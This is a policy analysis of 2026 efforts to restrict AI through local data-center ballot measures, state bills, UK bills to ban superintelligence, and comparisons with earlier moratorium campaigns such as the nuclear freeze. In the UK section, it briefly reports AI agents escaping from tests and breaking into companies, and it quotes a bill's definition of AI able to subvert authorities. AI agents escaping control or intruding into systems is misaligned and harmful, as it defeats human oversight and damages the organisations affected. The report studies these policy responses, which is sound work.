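| Maine, L.D. 307 | 20 megawatts or more | Until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it; override failed | Common Dreams |
| New York, legislature's bill | 20 megawatts or more | One year, plus permanent rules | Awaiting the governor's decision in late November | WXXI News |
| New York, governor's order | 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year | In force since July | WXXI News |
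| Texas, governor's pause | New connections to the grid | During an energy audit | Governor imposed it | Slade and colleagues |
| Ohio, proposed amendment | Above 25 megawatts | Permanent | Too few signatures for 2026 | Montminy |

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Montminy, who writes for a lobbying firm and tracked each measure, gives the same result.

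The widely quoted figure of 33 restrictive measures passed comes from an incomplete count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported early the next morning that 33 of 45 had passed, citing *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. At that point, another six results were leaning toward restriction and five places had posted no votes. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also reported 33 but gave the total as 41. Other outlets reported 43 of 44 or 44 of 47. The totals probably differ because the trackers included different questions, but every count shows the industry losing almost everywhere.

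Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them, so it is also misleading to say that 40 restrictive measures "passed". The 27 included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. In others, voters refused to rezone land, required a public vote on large projects, or demanded financial guarantees from developers. Only half of the 40 results banned or paused data centers, so Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the outcome when it describes every measure but one as banning construction or halting all planned facilities.

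The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against extra reviews for large developments. The industry won again on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters approved two measures to finance a data center already under construction. Voters had sided against data centers on all six measures earlier in the year, so by early December supporters of limits had won 46 of the year's 49 measures. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on December 15 (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

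These places are not a random sample of the country, because residents had used petitions to put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by September, and people are most likely to collect signatures where opposition is already strong. Still, the bias may be modest, since the vote was close to the result of a public poll. Across all the November measures, 77% of about 266,000 votes favored restriction, according to Slade and colleagues. In an August poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 75% of the public opposed data-center development in their communities.

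### Republican and Democratic places

Restrictions won easily both in states that voted for Trump in 2024 and in states that voted for Kamala Harris. The table compares places with published vote shares.

| Place | What voters decided | Share for restriction | State's 2024 winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California (June) | Ban | 86% | Harris | CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) |
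| Granville, Ohio | Ban | More than 82% | Trump | Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* |
| Joliet, Illinois | Non-binding question | Nearly 80% | Harris | Capital B |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | More than 78% | Trump | Alaska Native News |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban above 25 megawatts | More than 76% | Trump | Alaska Native News |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | Public votes on certain development subsidies | 66% | Trump | Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) |
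| Clarksville, Arkansas (December) | Financing for a project | About 35% | Trump | Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Extra reviews | 24% | Trump | Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* |

A state's presidential vote is a crude guide to a town's politics, and it would be better to compare each result with the same precincts' votes for president. Even so, Ohio, a Republican state, had by far the most measures, and voters there chose restriction in every one. Kansas, also a Republican state, passed three partial bans. One is a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

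The industry's only two victories were also in Republican states, but neither vote was simply about whether to allow data centers. Harwood's measure proposed reviews that would not have affected a large data center the town had already approved, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the result showed whether voters wanted data centers. Clarksville voted on bonds and tax breaks, and Republicans there took both sides. Aaron Pilkington, the local state representative, celebrated the result, while Debra Hobbs, a former state representative, had helped force the vote.

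### Why local measures pass

Residents can see and hear a data center, and many expect it to raise their electricity bills. In New York, people near proposed sites complained about noise and the strain on the grid. Most of the profits from AI go elsewhere, and a town that refuses a data center can still use every AI model on the market. Under a national pause, the same residents would have to give up better models to prevent a harm they have never experienced.

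Towns also have the legal power they need, because local governments already decide what people may build and where. A ban on data centers therefore needs no new agency and no definition of a dangerous model. The most common limit in November was 25 megawatts of electrical demand, which is much easier to measure than a model's abilities.

Getting a vote is also easier locally than in Congress. Campaigners in Upper Sandusky needed 212 valid signatures and collected 229. Supporters of a pause bill in the US Senate would first have to persuade party leaders to schedule a vote, and the bill would then need 60 votes.

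If this explanation is right, moratoriums should do worse where a data center's benefits stay local. Two cases fit that prediction, though they are too few to prove the explanation. In Clarksville, the developer, Serverfarm, donated $150,000 to the school district and opened a local office, and supporters expected more than 200 permanent jobs. About 65% of voters approved the financing, and Hobbs believes the company's spending helped persuade them. In Maine, the prospect of jobs in Jay was enough to stop a statewide bill.

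Developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Shortly after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which companies promise to pay for their own power, use less water, create local jobs and invest in communities (WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). Hochul's administration has suggested that developers provide $1 million in local benefits for each megawatt of a data center's power demand. If such offers work, opposition to data centers could shrink even if people remain just as worried about AI.

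Local bans also cost the industry less than a pause on AI models would, because a company can build somewhere else. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a legal analysis for developers and investors, predicts that demand for computing power will remain strong and that finished data centers will become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. The November votes may therefore raise costs and delay some projects, but they are unlikely to slow frontier AI much unless many more places adopt limits.

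Some measures may not stop the projects that prompted them. Residents of Sprigg Township, Ohio, spent most of 2026 trying to pause an Amazon data center, and in November voters approved zoning rules that gave the township new powers. At their first meeting after the vote, the trustees declined to adopt a one-year moratorium. Amazon's lawyers gave notice that the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules, according to WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*. State law often protects projects that already have approval from later bans.

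### Were voters trying to slow AI?

Opponents of data centers mostly gave reasons other than distrust of AI. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Capital B that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on doors. In Conneaut, Ohio, the organizer Joel Specht objected to building on usable farmland. Slade and colleagues cite a March Gallup poll in which 72% of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life concerns. This fits the Talking Points Memo survey, in which few people mentioned distrust of AI.

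The measures' design also suggests that voters were thinking about the buildings rather than about AI. A cap of 25 megawatts applies equally to a data center that trains AI and one that stores photographs. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, points out that not every facility can support AI. Cloud computing still accounts for most of the work data centers do, though AI is the main reason companies are building new ones, according to WVXU. Voters in Perry, Ohio, didn't ban data centers but required developers who want certain tax breaks to guarantee the jobs and revenue they promise, a condition that doesn't address fears of superintelligence.

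Some evidence suggests that concern about AI contributes to the opposition. Tietz accepted that some of it may come from this concern, and Tony McDonald, the developer of the Jay project, said of his critics that "part of their fear is fear of AI". Both men have an interest in blaming something other than the data centers. Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, provides stronger evidence. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* that the town was considering a six-month ban in September, although a data center was unlikely to come there. Residents may have been taking precautions, or they may have wanted to make a point about the technology.

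In a Siena poll, 63% of New York voters said they wouldn't want a data center in their area even after the state's moratorium ended. They may doubt that new rules would solve the local problems, or they may dislike AI however well companies manage the buildings. A survey experiment could separate these motives by describing a planned data center to everyone and telling a random half that it would train AI. If both halves opposed it equally, the building's use would matter little.

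For now, the votes are good evidence that people will restrict the AI industry when it builds near them, but weak evidence that they would support halting AI development. A pause campaign could still recruit people through these local fights. But it would have to persuade many of them to care about a different problem, and some would probably lose interest if a developer offered to pay for its own power and build farther away.

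### State bills on AI models

No state appears to have enacted a pause on training frontier models or a ban on superintelligence. A legislator may have proposed one in a bill that died in committee and attracted little attention. The frontier AI laws in California and New York regulate how developers handle risk but let development continue.

A single state has less reason to pause AI than to pause data centers. A town that blocks a data center avoids its local effects even if the company builds in the next county, but a state faces the same danger from frontier training if it moves across the border. A large state could instead require companies to pause as a condition of selling AI to its residents. Companies would probably challenge such a law in court, and Trump signed an executive order in late 2025 that aimed to block state regulation of AI.

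States have been more willing to stop particular products. On November 24, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots, which she presented as part of her efforts to protect children. The law halts one use of AI, but a company that obeys it can keep training the most capable models.

Four days earlier, Hochul had vetoed a much milder bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology firms lobbied against it, and Hochul wrote that it was inflexible and might be unconstitutional (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). She was the first governor to impose a statewide data-center moratorium, so her veto shows that a politician's support for restricting data centers does not reliably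 predict support for regulating AI models.

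## Legislatures outside the United States

Politicians from both left and right in the United Kingdom have backed a ban on superintelligence, whereas no Republican in Congress is known to support the Sanders–Casar bill. The British government opposes the ban, and its opposition matters more than the number of supporters. In 2026, the European Union delayed rules for AI companies but did not pause the companies' work.

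### What British politicians signed

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began contacting members of the UK Parliament in December 2024. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The article's two authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. They report that about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing.

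ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the country to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It doesn't mention a ban or a pause. The promise comes from the manifesto on which Labour won the 2024 election, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out. lgonza classes the statement as a "high" commitment, but a Labour member of Parliament (MP) who signed it was only asking the government to fulfil a manifesto promise.

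ControlAI's own position is much stricter. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argues that merely slowing AI development would not reduce the risk of extinction (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). The 125 signatures are good evidence of support for regulation, but they don't show how many politicians agree with him.

The table groups the 43 MPs named as supporters on ControlAI's website in May 2026 by the party for which they won their seats in 2024. ControlAI doesn't list its British supporters by party.

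| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Scottish National Party | 4 | 9 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | 4 | 4 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Northern Irish parties (SDLP and Alliance) | 2 | 3 |

Labour provided most of the names, but only about 6% of its MPs signed. Support was proportionally highest in the small parties. Conservatives are much more numerous among the signatories from the House of Lords, the upper chamber, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Members of the Lords are unelected and often have no further career in government to protect. Serving ministers must publicly support the government's policy, so their absence from the list is weak evidence of their private opinions.

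### Debates that could not end in a vote

The UK Parliament has debated the subject several times. MPs discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where nobody can call a vote (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). In the Lords, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on controlling advanced AI on January 8, 2026. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lords debates of this kind also end without a vote, so the speeches are the only record of where members stood.

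Ten members spoke before the minister in Hunt's debate, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Five favored a moratorium: Hunt, two Liberal Democrats, the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The Conservative Baroness Neville-Jones thought one "highly desirable" but impossible while Trump was president. Another Conservative, a second Labour peer and two peers without a party opposed a moratorium or thought it wouldn't work. The speakers disagreed more about whether anyone could enforce a halt than about the danger.

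Lord Markham, the other Conservative, argued that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that other countries can see. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he said, so a one-sided moratorium could hand it to a hostile state or a terrorist group. His comparison is doubtful for today's leading models, because training them takes very large data centers. The comparison would be stronger if developers found methods that needed much less computing power.

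Supporters answered with precedents. Hunt cited the committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. That example shows that a country can agree on a limit before a technology reaches it, but Britain could enforce the limit alone, and few companies had money at stake. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said every country had signed the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer within two years. Not every country had ratified it until 2009, although the main producers of the banned chemicals joined early.

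Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee AI where people use it. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 models, and said she couldn't speculate about new laws. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating use is pointless if a system is more intelligent than its regulator.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

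On September 8, 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an MP outside the government to make a short speech in favor of a new law. Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told colleagues "we need to take back control". That was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and it appeals to a concern about national sovereignty that many Conservatives share.

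The bill's definition of superintelligence covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. Ministers could also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources and inputs that might contribute to such a system. In the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, precursors are traits of the AI model itself. The British version seems to leave much more to ministers' judgment, which might make it easier for a cautious member to support and its effects harder for a company to predict.

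Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and 15 were former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, because the signatories backed a specific prohibition. It drew fewer names than the 93 ControlAI had collected at Westminster by May in support of binding regulation, but ControlAI had much longer to collect them.

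The UK government had already declined to back a ban on superintelligent AI. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate and vote on its principle, was due on November 13, but Sobel's bill isn't among the 22 bills from individual members that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day.

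A place on the list would probably not have helped, because members who win an annual ballot get priority for debate and other bills usually go forward only if nobody objects. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records MPs shouting "Object" as the bills on a clerk's list came up one after another. Each bill was put off to a later date without discussion.

### Milder proposals and the government's answer

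In March, Sobel had proposed a smaller step, an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs backed it, including John McDonnell from the left of Labour and Desmond Swayne from the right of the Conservatives. Operators could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into companies.

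The government rejected this idea too. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The objection resembles the American argument about China but is stronger in Britain, because most leading models come from the United States. It is less convincing when the danger is a system running in a British data center, which a minister could disconnect whatever other countries did.

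On October 19 the government offered its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers thus accepted that AI incidents needed a legal response but chose investigation over shutdown powers.

On September 14, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a comprehensive AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, mandatory transparency, a single regulator, and bans on uses incompatible with human rights (LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*). Within a week, Sobel, who chairs the committee, had backed both a ban on superintelligence and a cross-party plan to regulate AI. The plan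 is closer to what Labour promised in 2024, but the government had introduced neither the plan nor the ban by early December.

Burnham's language did become more urgent on November 30, when he told senior MPs that recursive self-improvement was bringing the world close to a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims, none of which requires a halt: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public benefit.

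ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to this change, but Burnham had other reasons to act. The AI Security Institute had warned him about the growing risks, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A cyberattack, which the government believed used AI, had also hit its welfare department. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that officials were told of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

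### Why the cabinet decides

The British government controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so it can block a bill it dislikes by declining to schedule it rather than defeating it in a vote. A prime minister normally leads the majority party, whose MPs depend on the leadership for promotion and can lose their place in the party if they rebel. These MPs risk much more by voting against the government on an important bill than by signing a statement.

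AI companies seem to have recognized that ministers make the decisions. lgonza found that disclosures covering late 2024 through 2025 show at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of parliament, so these figures don't measure either side's total influence.

MPs' signatures have had mixed results in earlier British campaigns. In 2005, Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a binding climate law, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion in favor. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008. Since 2020, the Zero Hour campaign has won the support of 192 MPs for a further climate and nature bill, but no government has adopted it.

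Rebellion can also change government policy. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum on membership of the European Union. They lost, but in January 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum. The 25 Labour MPs on ControlAI's list are too few to threaten the majority Labour won in 2024, and they haven't had to vote against their party on AI.

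If a British cabinet decided to pause AI, it would face fewer obstacles than supporters of a pause face in Congress. It could pass the bill with its own party's votes. Britain has no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule or the presidential veto, and the Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. A pause could therefore go from hopeless to likely if the cabinet changed its mind, though the next cabinet could repeal it just as quickly. Britain would still need American support for an international moratorium, as Neville-Jones pointed out.

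Radicals can also gain influence through coalition governments. When no party has a majority, a small party can demand a policy in return for its votes, even if most of the legislature wouldn't have chosen it. All the Green and Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024 signed ControlAI's statement, so AI regulation could come up in negotiations if a future government needed their votes. But they would have to value it more than their demands on climate or Welsh self-government. They have also endorsed binding rules, which a larger party could grant without agreeing to a pause.

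### The European Union's pause in regulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, postponed those duties. Supporters of a delay argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Like the proposed moratorium on American state laws, the delay applied to AI regulation, not AI development.

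A vote for the Omnibus is weak evidence of opposition to an AI pause. A member of the European Parliament could consistently support both giving makers of hiring software more time to comply and banning superintelligence, since the two policies affect different systems.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the same figure to define which models it would halt. European lawmakers could base a pause on this existing category, whereas Congress would have to create one.

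A supporter of a pause in the European Parliament would need the European Commission's cooperation to get a bill like Sobel's formally proposed, because members can't introduce legislation themselves. They can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, but it may refuse if it explains why. Once the Commission makes a proposal, both the Parliament and the member states' governments normally have to approve it.

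## How earlier moratorium campaigns fared in Congress

Congress has apparently never voted on halting AI development, but it has voted on halting other technologies. In the early 1980s, a campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race won most of its local referendums and a vote in the House, then lost in the Senate. Bans on human cloning passed the House in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. A bill to suspend the federal government's use of facial recognition stalled in committee.

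Three cases can't show how often such campaigns succeed, and these are among the best-known attempts at a broad halt. None became law. Congress has passed narrower moratoriums. For more than two decades, it used annual spending bills to block new oil drilling off much of the coast. In 1992, after Moscow had stopped its own nuclear tests, Congress attached a nine-month halt in testing to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed although he disliked the halt. The three failures are therefore better evidence about broad, stand-alone bills than about moratoriums in general.

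### The nuclear freeze and the defeat of 1982

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, a sympathetic history adapted from a book about the AI industry, attributes much of the idea's appeal to its simplicity. Earlier campaigns had opposed particular weapons with technical arguments and often asked the United States to act alone.

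In November 1980, activists put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In November 1982, the freeze passed or was leading in states from New Jersey to Montana but lost in two rural Arkansas counties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. Arizona also rejected it. The Nation reports that the referendums covered about a third of the American electorate and that polls found at least 70% support for a freeze by both the United States and the Soviet Union.

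The freeze referendums asked voters about national policy, while the data-center measures of 2026 mostly concerned nearby construction. An advisory question on pausing AI would be closer to the freeze referendums. It would show whether the support found in polls lasts through a local campaign, although voters could still say yes without giving anything up.

In June 1982, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the nuclear freeze and endorsed Reagan's plan to cut U.S. and Soviet warheads by a third (The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal*, 1982). Two weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the freeze. Seven Republicans voted in favor even though Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet military advantage (The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*).

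When the resolution reached the House floor on August 5, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, proposed a substitute that also called for a freeze, but only after both countries had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The House adopted the substitute 204–202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*), so it would have failed if one member had switched sides. The House then passed the amended resolution 273–125, so dozens of members who had opposed the substitute must have voted for the final version.

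Broomfield's amendment shows how a milder substitute can defeat a strict proposal. Members could vote for something called a freeze and still support the president. Benjamin Gilman, a New York Republican, added language to the substitute calling the consequences of a continued arms race unacceptable. He was running against a Democrat whom local freeze groups had endorsed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November* called the race probably the clearest political test of the movement. Gilman won. In other places, supporting the freeze was the greater risk. A Texas congressman told the paper that only a vote to raise taxes would hurt him more than a vote for the freeze.

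Reagan had already offered an alternative on March 31, 1982, when he promised to reduce nuclear arsenals dramatically. A New York Times headline, reprinted in a packet from the Congressional Reference Division, described the pledge as designed to stem the drive for a freeze. His plan sounded more ambitious than the freeze, which would have left existing weapons in place, but it let the United States keep building new ones during negotiations. An administration that opposed an AI pause could similarly promise a future treaty with China while American companies kept training larger models.

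### What the House passed in 1983

The 1982 midterms gave Democrats 26 more House seats. CBS found that 55% of new members favored a nuclear freeze, compared with 49% of incumbents. In March 1983, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new freeze resolution 27–9, with four Republicans in favor (Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*). The House debated it for more than 40 hours over seven weeks, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. It passed on May 4 by 278 votes to 149, with 60 Republicans voting yes and 43 Democrats voting no (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*).

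Support for the original idea grew less than the increase from 202 votes to 278 suggests. In March, opponents proposed an amendment to let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions. It failed by only 215 to 209, according to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*. The freeze side won just under 51% of the votes cast, compared with just under 50% the previous August. The two amendments were different, but in both votes the House was almost evenly divided over whether to insist on a freeze despite the president's objections.

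Amendments made the final freeze resolution much easier to support. According to Voteview's summary, the United States could modernize and deploy weapons until both countries ratified an agreement. After that, each side could still replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type. The resolution also protected weapons research and left room for NATO's plan to station new American missiles in Europe. An amendment from Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, would cancel a freeze if reductions didn't follow within a specified time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called the result nonbinding and "largely symbolic".

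When Democratic leaders moved to limit further amendments that spring, all 214 votes in favor came from Democrats, and 160 Republicans voted no. Some of the 60 Republicans who backed the final resolution may have objected only to limiting debate, but others probably would not have voted for it without the amendments.

Both sides claimed victory. Reagan still opposed the resolution, but he said the debate had exposed the flaws of an immediate freeze and called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome" (Reagan Library (1983)). Later that month, the House released money for flight tests of the MX, a new nuclear missile of the kind the freeze was meant to stop, evidently with the support of many members who had voted for the freeze.

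The Republican-controlled Senate took up the freeze on October 31, when Edward Kennedy offered it as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. Senators killed the amendment by voting 58–40 to table it (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*). Tabling takes only a simple majority, and the freeze's supporters were about ten votes short of one, so the filibuster wasn't what stopped it. Under current rules, a binding AI pause would need more than a simple majority in the Senate.

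Public concern peaked after these votes. *The Nation* reports that 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem in December 1983, nearly four times the share in July. The increase followed *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million people watched. Support for an AI pause could also peak at the wrong time, especially if an accident drew attention to AI just after Congress had voted or adjourned.

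In 1984 every major Democratic presidential candidate endorsed the nuclear freeze. The party's nominee, Walter Mondale, then lost 49 states. Most voters had other reasons to choose Reagan, but the result looked like a rejection of the freeze. Randy Kehler, who had organized the first referendum, came to regret allying with politicians who supported the idea mainly because they disliked the president.

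### Whether the campaign influenced arms control

Henry Maar, a historian of the movement, argues that public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. The Nation's account supports him with evidence from inside the Reagan administration. Reagan's communications director said the freeze was widely seen as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the administration's defense policies. National security adviser William Clark wanted to hide the fact that activists had the administration's attention. In April 1982, Reagan told protesters "I'm with you" and said a nuclear war could not be won. He later suggested to his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons, and in 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to start abolishing them.

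Conservative critics think the freeze was a mistake that Reagan was right to resist. Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Defenders of Reagan's policy point out that an immediate freeze would have stopped him from deploying the missiles he later traded away in the 1987 treaty. They argue that the Soviet Union negotiated seriously because the United States kept building. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 is another explanation, and it doesn't depend on either the protesters or the missiles.

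The internal statements are strong evidence that the campaign worried the administration, and the timing suggests that it changed how Reagan spoke about nuclear war. The campaign's effect on the treaties is much less certain, because it had faded before he signed one. Public pressure may have made an agreement more attractive to Reagan, and the missiles may also have given him something to offer in return. A failed campaign for an AI pause could likewise encourage an administration to negotiate or accept milder rules, but the nuclear case can't show how likely that is.

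### Human cloning

The cloning bans had advantages that an AI pause lacks. President George W. Bush supported them, the affected industry was small, and nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning a baby. The House passed a ban by 265–162 in July 2001, with 63 Democrats joining 200 Republicans, and passed another by 241–155 in February 2003.

Both bills banned creating cloned human embryos for any purpose, including medical research, and set prison terms of up to ten years for violations. Many scientists and patient groups hoped that stem cells from cloned embryos would lead to treatments. Representative Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed substitutes that would have banned only cloning meant to produce a child. The House rejected them 178–249 in 2001 and 174–231 in 2003.

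The Senate could not settle the same dispute. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the broad ban. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, wanted to ban reproductive cloning but permit the research. Neither side had 60 votes, and neither bill became law.

Many supporters of the broad cloning ban preferred no law to a narrower one, contrary to the spatial model. The narrower ban would have let scientists create cloned embryos but not implant them, and opponents of embryo research thought this would require destroying the embryos. In 2007 the House rejected a ban limited to reproductive cloning, 204–213.

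The Sanders–Casar bill also combines a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, with a halt to current work. A separate superintelligence ban wouldn't require anything that supporters of a pause consider wrong, so they would have less reason to block it than opponents of embryo research had to block a narrow cloning ban. They might still object if it overrode stricter state laws or officially endorsed continued development below the limit.

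### Facial recognition

San Francisco barred its city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen other cities adopted restrictions over the next few years. Concern in Congress briefly crossed party lines. At a House committee hearing in May 2019, the conservative Republican Jim Jordan called for a "time-out" on the technology, and the Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, shared many of his concerns.

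The coalition did not stay united behind a bill. Democratic Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley proposed a federal moratorium in June 2020, and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley led the House version. The bill would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress explicitly authorized it, and withheld some grants from police departments that lacked similar limits. No Republican joined the original sponsors. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it never got a floor vote.

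A milder bill from Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Mike Lee, which would have required a warrant for prolonged tracking, also failed to pass. Some places later loosened their restrictions. New Orleans, for example, let its police use facial recognition again in 2022 to investigate violent crimes. Local victories did not produce a national law, and some were partly reversed, which is a warning for campaigners who hope that data-center moratoriums will lead to a pause on AI.

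### How an AI pause compares

The table sets these campaigns beside the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear freeze | Cloning bans | Facial recognition moratorium | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the halt | Both superpowers' testing, production and deployment | All human cloning, including research | Federal agencies' use, with pressure on local police | Training and modification of advanced models, and new releases |
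| Industry affected | Large weapons contractors, paid by the government | A few laboratories and small companies | A small part of several large companies' business | Some of the country's most valuable companies |
| Cross-party coalition | Most House Democrats and 60 Republicans | Most House Republicans and 63 Democrats in 2001 | Shared concern, but no Republican among the original sponsors | No known Republican sponsor |
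| Milder alternative | Reductions first, then a freeze | Ban only reproductive cloning | Require warrants | Audits, testing and kill switches |
| Fear of foreign rivals | Soviet military superiority | Research moving abroad | Minor | China taking the lead |

Congress had a milder alternative in every case, and this most clearly hurt the nuclear freeze in 1982. The cloning bans failed even though no powerful industry opposed them and there was no military rival to worry about. Persuading AI companies to accept a pause, or China to join one, would therefore remove major objections, but Congress still might not pass a law.

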